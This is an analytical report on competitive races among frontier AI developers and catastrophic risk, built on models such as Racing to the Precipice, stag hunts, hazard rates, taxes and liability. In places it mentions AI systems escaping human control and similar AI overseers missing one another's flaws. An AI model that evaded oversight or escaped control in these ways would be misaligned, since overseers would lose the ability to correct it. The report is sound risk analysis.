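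He also doubts the discount is large enough to matter. He counts three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of extinction may still be unacceptable. A company can also keep each increase small by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total grows by about ten points a month, and each company measures its next step against a baseline the others have just raised. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than its rival limits this increase somewhat, since two companies cannot each be stricter than the other, but both could still lower their standards nearly to those of a careless third company.

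The commenter gave this example in reply to Krueger's estimate of a third to a tenth. In the example, the third developer adds 2.88 of the 89.28 percentage points of total risk, or about 3%. Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple and works better when the risks are small. He added that shared technology also lowers marginal risk.

The commenter agreed that this kind of calculation ignores the possibility of coordination, which is a serious omission. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that leaving would lower the risk by less than three points, but if all three left, the risk would fall by 89 points. If all their systems share exactly the same flaw, each developer's marginal risk is zero, even though the total risk is 10%. Marginal risk measures what one developer would achieve by stopping alone, so it is the wrong measure for a government or treaty that could stop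 several at once. This supports Krueger's complaint that the norm discourages cooperation.

Another commenter thought that Krueger had missed the real justification for joining the race. The commenter said that people who work on advanced AI for safety reasons believe they improve the odds of a good future, which would make their marginal risk negative rather than small. Krueger answered that he was criticising the norm, not particular people's reasons for their work.

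### Risk that accumulates over time

This report has so far assumed that each system has a single chance to fail, but systems stay in use and developers keep making new ones. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) considers a future in which AI could improve very quickly to far beyond human ability, and every development project carries some risk of extinction. Humanity's chances of survival then decay exponentially until something ends the period of risk. *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014) argues that even accidental misuse of very powerful AI would probably lead to catastrophe if people used it often enough.

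Models of this process usually use a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up, and a cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of about 11%. If the risks are independent, two developers running for six months each produce the same total hazard as one running for a year.

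Halving the hazard reduces a small probability of catastrophe by almost half, but a large one by less. A 10% chance falls to 5.1%, while a 75% chance falls only to 50%, because many of the avoided failures would have happened in addition to others.

If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it is 37% over a century and 0.004% over a millennium. Halving the risk doubles the average wait for the catastrophe from 100 to 200 years and raises the chance of avoiding it for a century to 61%, but the chance over a millennium is still below 1%. Weaker incentives that only made dangerous projects half as frequent would have this effect, giving people much more time without ending the danger.

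If the risk instead starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a tenth every year, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is only 9.5%. Starting at 0.5% lowers that chance to 4.9%, so halving the risk now roughly halves the long-run risk too. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, likewise finds that humanity can survive indefinitely if the risk falls fast enough.

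The Oxford paper also distinguishes state risks, which last as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from transition risks, which people face once, when they move from one situation to another. A dangerous AI system in use poses a state risk, while the switch to superintelligence may be largely a transition risk. State risks are worth reducing as early as possible, but postponing a transition risk does not in itself make it smaller.

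The compounding argument thus depends on whether the risk persists. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an essay about models of long-term survival, objected that the assumption of constant risk does a great deal of the work, because it guarantees that humans eventually go extinct. Dewey does not assume that the period of risk must last forever. He finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end it:

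- international coordination
- a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own to keep the world safe
- a project that uses powerful AI to stop dangerous projects elsewhere
- some other decisive technological advantage

Everything on the list except international coordination would probably concentrate enormous power in one project or one machine.

### Whether careful building makes the number unimportant

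Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how its developer tests them. The risk that people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong.

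The risk per system is not constant, but the total can still be calculated if failures are independent. Ten systems at 1% each have a total risk of 9.6%, about the same as one system at 10%. Greater care can therefore offset a larger number of systems, provided that nearly all developers take it. If nine developers bring their risk down to 1% and the tenth remains at 20%, the total is 27%. It falls to 26% if one of the careful developers leaves, and to 9% if the careless one does. In such a case, a measure that discourages all developers equally might remove a careful one and barely reduce the total risk.

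Amodei also believes that a company like his can lower the overall risk by existing. If failures are independent, the company's own systems can only add to the total, so any benefit must come from its influence on others. He calls this influence a "Race to the Top", in which competitors adopt published safety methods and copy responsible practices to attract staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is some evidence that practices spread, but it does not show that they spread fast enough to outweigh the risk from one more frontier developer.

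If the first system decides the outcome, a careful newcomer can lower the risk without influencing other developers. Suppose somebody is certain to build superintelligence. If there are two equally fast developers, each with a 10% chance of aligning its system, the chance of doom is 90%. Adding a third, equally fast developer with a 90% chance of aligning its system lowers the chance of doom to 63%, because the third developer might finish first.

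On the other hand, a newcomer may make everyone else hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies racing for a commercial prize. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given share of compute spent on research doesn't depend on the number of companies, so an extra company affects the danger only by changing how fast they all go. The probability of catastrophe still rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

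These percentages are illustrative, because Gan takes the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and fits the model to it. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each additional company adds its own fixed hazard. Companies may then put less compute into research as rivals join, but the total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five.

### Whether extra systems can defend against bad ones

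Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending people against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, an additional system might prevent more harm than it causes. A simple model shows how good a defender it would have to be. Let each of *n* systems fail with probability *p*, and let each of the others have an independent chance *d* of stopping that failure. The expected number of failures that nothing stops is

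*n* × *p* × (1 − *d*)^(*n* − 1)

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 50%, this number is 0.1 for one system, 0.03 for five and 0.002 for ten, so many systems are much safer than one. With *d* at only 10%, it rises from 0.1 for one system to 0.33 for five and 0.39 for ten. Adding one more system to *n* existing ones reduces the expected number only if *d* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), so the chance of stopping a failure must exceed 50% for the second system but only about 9% for the eleventh.

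Those figures are too optimistic if the defenders have the same weaknesses as the systems they guard against. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten layered safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten times if they are perfectly correlated. After comparing seven alignment techniques, they tentatively conclude that many ways of failing are common to several of them.

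Correlation between systems' failures therefore means that an extra system adds less danger, because it would mostly fail when the others fail anyway, but for the same reason it is a worse guard against those failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes how such a guard could fail in software security. One AI introduces a flaw, a second misses it because it has the same blind spot, and a third never tests for it. Research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and that similar agents can oversee one another poorly.

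Defenders also need time to look for weaknesses in software before an attacker exploits them. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, later systems will arrive too late to help. A good defence doesn't necessarily require many frontier developers, because one developer can run thousands of copies of a trustworthy model. But those copies would tend to miss the same problems, so a few systems built in different ways would probably protect people better than many similar ones.

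## Why developers build risky systems, and why competition lowers their care

Each developer decides for itself whether to build another AI system and how much care to take, and no one decides how many systems the world should have. Developers weigh mainly their own gains and losses. A developer can have reasons to build a system it believes is dangerous, and competition from rivals gives it reasons to take less care.

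### Building in spite of the danger

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why even people with ordinary values might build advanced AI that could kill everyone. Most of the harm would fall on others, so a builder's own share of it can be smaller than the gain. A builder who expects others to go ahead anyway also sees little point in abstaining.

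In one of its examples, a person who needs a lawyer can pay $10,000 for a human or $100 for an AI system. They believe that the system is poorly motivated and that relying on such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and they care about this. But one more client adds very little to the problem, and the human costs $9,900 more. Suppose a million people face this choice, and each would pay $50,000 to avoid the harm caused if they all hired the AI. If every client contributes equally, one client's decision to hire the AI costs that client five cents and the million clients together $50,000. When they all hire the AI, each saves $9,900 but ends up $40,100 worse off overall.

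Developers can reason in the same way about each new model. AI Impacts describes someone who thinks models become a threat to humanity at some unknown scale and gives the next model a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. If this person values humanity's future at less than ten careers, the expected loss from building the model is less than a tenth of a career, and calling off the project could easily set their career back by more than that. If developers go ahead fifty times, each time with an independent 1% chance of building a dangerous model, the chance that somebody has built one is 39.5%.

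Barnett objects that extinction would kill the builders too. Fear for themselves and their families will make builders take fewer risks, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because they still don't account for the harm to most of the other eight billion people.

Even the prospect of a large personal loss may not stop a developer who thinks others will create the danger anyway. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit by building a system, would lose 50 in a catastrophe, and thinks the system has a 10% chance of causing one. If nobody else could build it, the expected loss would be 5, and the developer would not build. Now suppose the developer sees a 90% chance that others will build the system and create the same risk whatever it does. Its own choice matters only in the other 10% of cases, so building adds an expected loss of only 0.5, and it goes ahead. It would do so whenever it put the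 chance of others building above 80%. If several developers reason this way, their predictions about each other come true: they all build, and each faces an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 1.

The argument works only if the risk is shared. If each system's 10% risk were independent, a second system would still add 9 percentage points to the total risk and about 4.5 to the expected loss. The developer should then stop even if somebody else were certain to build.

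*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also describes a race in which everyone can lose. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the risks and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Another possible explanation is that they believe their own systems will be safe.

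AI Impacts gives further reasons to expect people to accept such risks. In many scenarios the harm comes decades after the decisions that caused it, people usually care less about future strangers than about themselves now, and many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity survives in the long run. These reasons explain well why people might accept a slow loss of human influence, but they explain less well why developers would take risks when they expect any catastrophe to come within their own working lives.

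### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think the AI race can't be stopped often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by building, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither builds than if both do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives nuclear weapons as an example. Building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from the other. A country that builds alone therefore gets +1 and its rival gets −2, and if both build, each gets −1. Both countries build, although each would have got 0 if neither had.

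In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if they expect the other to do the same, and to hunt rabbits otherwise. Mutual restraint can therefore last without punishment if each player trusts the other to keep to it. Trust isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each player would exploit the other's restraint.

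Which of the two games AI resembles depends on how dangerous it is. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, and suppose that losing the race costs just as much. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control, and *D* the loss to each side if that happens. If nobody builds, both get 0. A player who builds alone can expect

(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*

This is negative, so that a player who trusts the other should hold back, if

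*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety campaigns, who wrote that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, his claim would be true only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

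In Time magazine, Grace made the same point without the algebra. In a classic arms race, one side can always get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. Her payoff table, given earlier, also includes both games, a prisoner's dilemma when building carries no risk of destruction and a stag hunt when that risk is 50%. She adds that the players' interests differ from the public's, since most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal.

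The value of winning is the weak point in this argument. A commenter on the essay noted that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever instead of ageing and dying. Someone who values that prize as much as they fear catastrophe has a threshold of 50%. The two players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one player estimates the risk at 20% while the other estimates it at 5%. The second player will build whatever the first does. The first, knowing this, has nothing to gain by holding back and will build too.

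Even in a stag hunt, restraint may require a lot of trust. In this model, holding back is the better choice only if a player's confidence that the other will also hold back is greater than

(1 − *p*) × *W* / (*p* × *D*)

With *D* still nine times *W*, a player who puts the risk at 12% has to be 81% sure that the other will hold back before doing the same. The required confidence falls to 44% at a risk of 20%, and to 11% at 50%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes, doubts that a treaty could provide such confidence, because being months behind might mean being left behind permanently. A greater fear of losing the race raises the confidence that each player needs, but it does not change the threshold, since nobody loses if nobody builds. His worry is therefore a reason to expect restraint to be fragile, but it does not turn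 a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds much the same pattern when companies can change their pace at any time. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the most capable system is ahead of safety research. Both companies race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

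The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much further rivalry can push companies. Each of two companies keeps developing as long as further progress raises its profits proportionally faster than it raises the accumulated risk of disaster. In one example, progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 0.3, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. If the companies always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 22%. If better technology also wins customers from the rival, it can be worth continuing until the hazard reaches 0.8. The chance of disaster is then between 44% and 78%, depending on when they stop. Both companies fully understand the danger in this example, and each can see at once when the other stops.

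### How a race makes developers less careful

So far the developers have only chosen whether to build and when to stop. They also choose how carefully to build, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, produced the best-known model of that choice. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, and these quantities determine what happens:

- Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
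- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

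Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When *μ* is 1, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by as much as a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, choose the same safety level and win with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI has to be safe for the difference to matter. The gain from cutting is therefore *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less safe by *ε*, which gives *ε*/*n*.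 Neither raising nor lowering safety pays when the two are equal:

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If *μ* is at least *e* × *n*, the teams take full care. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. When *e* and *μ* are both 1, this is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to 0% and 60%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

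Now let each team know its own capability but not anyone else's. Weak teams cut more corners than strong ones, because they need to. Balancing gain and cost as before gives a team of capability *x* a safety level of *x*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* = *e* × *n* − *e* + 1. The strongest team always wins. The best of *n* random capabilities averages *n* × *μ*/(*n* + 1), so if *μ* is less than *K*, the probability of disaster is

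1 − (*μ* × *n*) / ((*n* + 1) × *K*)

If *μ* is at least *K*, teams with a capability above *K* take full care, and the probability is

(*K*/*μ*)^*n* / (*n* + 1)

When all capabilities are public, only the gap *Δ* between the two strongest teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least *e*. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to *Δ* below the leader's, and at that point winning would be worth no more to the runner-up than losing. A close race is therefore the most dangerous kind. If *μ* is less than *e*, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e* × (*n* + 1)). For a larger *μ*, it is

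1 − *μ*/(*e* × (*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e* × (*n* + 1) × *μ*^*n*)

These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of capability *μ* | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
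| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

The table confirms the fairly obvious results that danger falls when teams dislike each other less and when capability matters more. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the other values.

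More teams usually mean more danger, which is why Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge. The exception occurs with private information when capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 44% with five teams and 19% with two when *μ* is 2, but 4.0% with five and 4.7% with two when *μ* is 4. In the second case, the winner of a five-team race is more likely to have cut corners (24% against 14%), but it cuts fewer of them because the best of five teams is usually quite strong. A winner that has cut corners therefore causes a disaster one time in six with five teams, compared with one time in three with two.

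### Which assumptions carry the result

Each team cuts corners in this model because safety work always slows a team down and only the winner gets to build. Both assumptions are questionable. Some safety work also makes a product more useful. Customers don't want a system that ignores their instructions, for example, so companies would work on that even if they had no concern about catastrophe. And a company that comes second in the AI market can still earn a lot of money. The more a company can earn in second place, the less reason it has to take risks to come first.

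The model also assumes that the highest score wins for certain, so that even a minuscule advantage can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a state with a given lead in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues. As *m* falls towards 0, luck determines the winner, cutting corners achieves nothing, and both states take full care.

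This changes the conclusion about information. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. The second effect is stronger in very decisive races between hostile states, so public information is more dangerous than private information there, but it is safer in less decisive races. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes when *m* is about 6. States that don't even know their own capability are still never in more danger than states that know only their own. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* against sharing information therefore depends on an assumption that may be wrong for AI.

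Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, for instance because both states test dangerous prototypes. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it only partly but slow it down just as much. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose only 55% of the safety level they would choose if only the winner's carelessness could cause a disaster. If AI systems can cause catastrophes independently, runners-up therefore both add risk of their own and make the leader more careless.

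The history of the atomic bomb fits the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results openly. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast quite well when they would have a bomb. Funding grew rapidly, and scientists kept their results secret instead of publishing them. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He and his colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but they remained worried until after the first test. Albert Einstein later wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

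The United States also overestimated the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and in 1957 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't really test it, but they show governments racing hard against rivals who were much further behind than the governments thought.

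Frontier AI has features of both kinds of race. Developers improve on methods they already know work, and Emery-Xu and colleagues associate this with high decisiveness. But no company has yet won so completely that the others gave up. A developer who thinks superintelligence will decide the race permanently has more reason to cut corners than one who expects a long competition for customers, even if both face the same rivals.

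Economists disagree about how the number of rivals affects care. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Polborn (2025), a coauthor of that paper, found in an earlier model that the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and that further competitors reduce recklessness. In that model, all players end up equally reckless, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of recklessness can last. This disagreement and the exception in the model by Armstrong and colleagues make it hard to say in general how much safer four developers would be than five. The models agree much more that a single developer without rivals would be more careful than two competing developers.

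### Do people behave like this?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how many rounds were left.

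People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People who disliked risk in a separate test did not play significantly more safely either. But in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was less robust.

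The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so other experiments should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The players' risks affected only themselves, unlike those of AI developers. If anything, that makes their behaviour more worrying, since they cut corners even though they couldn't pass the harm on to others. The experiment also suggests that warning developers about the danger could be less effective than changing what they see their rivals do.

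Evidence from inside the companies is mostly anecdotal. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He said that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors to the most advanced model than about safety (Fortune, 2026). His account is one person's judgement, and it can't show how the companies would behave without rivals.

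### Joining the race to make it safer

Some developers accept most of this and conclude that careful people should take part. This reasoning underlies the race to the top, the strategy of influencing other companies described earlier. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and presents his strategy as a way to counteract it. He stresses that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

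In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careful newcomer may do little to reduce the risk through its own care. When two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, and don't know anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team like them would raise it to 67%. If the third team instead always takes complete care, it wins less than 4% of the time, because care slows it down. The other two lower their safety level slightly, from 50% to 48%, and the chance of disaster stays almost exactly at 50%. In the earlier example, a careful third developer reduced the chance of doom from 90% to 63%, but only because it was as fast as the others despite its care.

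A newcomer can do far more good by making safety easier for everyone to achieve. If it publishes methods that halve the speed a team must give up for a given level of safety, the effect is the same as doubling *μ*. Three teams competing equally hard would then have a 33% chance of disaster, less than the 50% that two teams had before. This is the best case for a race to the top, and it doesn't require the newcomer to be any more careful than its rivals. But the methods must work against catastrophic failures, and other companies must adopt them without using the saved effort to go faster.

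A cautious company might also lead its rivals to slow down. UChicago News reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this happens when a firm convincingly commits to slower and safer development, and all the firms can end up better off. Rivals have no reason to slow down if the company might drop its promise as soon as it falls behind.

In these models, a leader can take more care the further ahead it is. Amodei likewise thinks that a race to the top works better from the front, because a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards. But he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He writes that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, and that it has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Nobody can say whether those sacrifices outweigh the acceleration without knowing what Anthropic's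 rivals would have done in its absence.

The technology critic Dave Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The sale, on 19 November 2026, raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

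The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that AI systems which improve themselves could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Krueger, Dietterich and Soares, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center has more specific objections of its own. It objects that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped its commitments to pause on its own.

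People as far apart as Soares and Verdon can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether the company makes a catastrophe more likely. The charge about pausing is the most relevant here. If rivals slow down only for a company whose promises they believe, then weakening a promise reduces the influence over rivals that is supposed to justify taking part. Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could leave the frontier to less careful developers. In Time, Grace compares this kind of reasoning to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person decides to sprint, betting that they can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. Bob can reason the same way, even if the first person is right about him.

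## Ways to weaken the incentive to build another system

A race attracts more teams the more it is worth to the winner. Suppose that *n* teams compete for a prize *V*, each pays *C* to take part, and all have the same chance of winning. Each team can then expect to gain *V*/*n* − *C*. Teams keep joining as long as this is positive, so their number settles at about

*n* = *V*/*C*

If the prize is 100 and entry costs 10, ten teams enter and each just breaks even. Taxing away half the prize or doubling the cost of entry reduces the number of teams to five. If each team's system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, going from ten teams to five lowers the total risk from 40% to 23%. If the 5% comes entirely from a shared flaw, the total risk is 5% with either ten teams or five.

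A measure far short of a ban could therefore reduce the number of builders. But in the model, the last team to enter barely breaks even, and this may not be true of frontier AI. If a shortage of compute keeps the field to five companies, and the prize is worth fifty times the cost of entry, halving the prize would drive nobody out. The prize would have to shrink by more than 90% before any company had a reason to leave. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion seem to think the prize is very large.

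Reducing the gain from coming first can help even if no company drops out, because each has less reason to hurry. Some measures reduce the number of companies building AI, some only make them hurry less, and a few reduce the number but make the remaining companies hurry more, or the reverse.

### A race in which the losers pay too

The entry model treats all teams as equally strong. An all-pay contest, in which every team loses what it spent whether or not it wins, lets them differ. Suppose a team that puts in *x* units of effort wins a prize of 1 with probability

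*a* × *x* / (*b* + *X*)

Here *X* is the total effort of all teams, *a* is this team's highest possible chance of winning, and *b* measures how hard the research is. Each unit of effort costs *c*. If a team wants the highest possible chance of winning and will spend until it only breaks even, it keeps adding effort until the total reaches *a*/*c* − *b*.

A leading team with an *a* of 0.5, a *b* of 10 and a *c* of 0.01 breaks even when total effort is 40. A weaker rival with an *a* of 0.4 breaks even at 30. The leader puts in 40 units, and the rival stays out because any effort it added would lose money. Only the strongest team enters, or several teams if they are exactly tied for strongest. This fits the small number of frontier developers, but not the fact that there are several.

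Having fewer teams does not always reduce the danger, because one very ambitious team can be more likely to build the system than two that watch their costs. The lone leader has a 40% chance of building it. If the leader cared about profit instead of victory, it would spend less, so the rival would enter. The leader would then put in 8 units and the rival 22, and the chance that either succeeds would be 32%.

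A tax that takes half the prize cuts the lone leader's effort from 40 units to 15, but lowers the leader's chance of success only from 40% to 30%. If the tax is 80% or more, nobody competes. The rate could also depend on how dangerous the winning system is, from 0% for a safe system to 100% for the most dangerous. That would reward care, but officials would have to judge the danger correctly, and they couldn't collect the tax after the worst outcomes because nobody would be left to pay it. Teams could also move to a country with lower taxes.

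Adding a second prize worth a quarter of the first, for a system that is useful but not dominant, raises the leader's effort from 40 to 50 and its chance of building the dominant system from 40% to 42%. This assumes that the leader's best possible chance of winning only the second prize is 40%. A good second prize makes companies less desperate to come first, but it also draws more money into the race.

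Governments could offer such prizes by buying AI. They could pay for systems that are useful but not dominant, write safety constraints into the contracts, and bring companies together so that they don't duplicate one another's work. Governments would still be paying people to build AI, so the case for procurement depends on how well governments can specify and check what they buy.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

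A developer that expects to pay for the harm its systems do to others has less to gain from building them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes several ways to strengthen that expectation. He explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages (damages beyond compensation). He favours strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless.

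Compensation alone cannot deter a catastrophe. Weil points out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer or might leave no working courts. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, meaning accidents that a developer can afford to pay for but that arose from a risk of something far worse.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 million. Suppose the system also has a 1% chance of causing a related near miss. If courts awarded $10 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer would expect to pay $100 million, which equals the expected damage.

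The method is inadequate when the risk is large. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the expected damage would be $1 trillion. Even with a 10% chance of a near miss, the punitive damages would have to be $10 trillion, which no AI company could pay. Fear of bankruptcy would still make developers more careful, but punitive damages cannot fully reflect the risks of several per cent that many researchers worry about.

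In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges other gaps. Some catastrophes may happen without an earlier near miss for courts to punish. Progress at one laboratory can also push the leading ones to hurry and take less care, and he thinks courts could not sensibly hold that laboratory liable for what the others do.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay premiums before anything goes wrong. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil wants the insurance requirements to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities and to cover training as well as deployment. Insurers would then have a reason to find out how dangerous a system is. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that owes nothing for an accident has nothing to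 insure against. Insurers also can't cover losses larger than their own funds, so premiums would leave out most of the cost of a catastrophe.

In principle, liability drives out the most dangerous builders, because it costs them the most. Without compulsory insurance, it could instead drive out safer builders and leave more dangerous ones in business, since a small company with few assets has little to lose in court.

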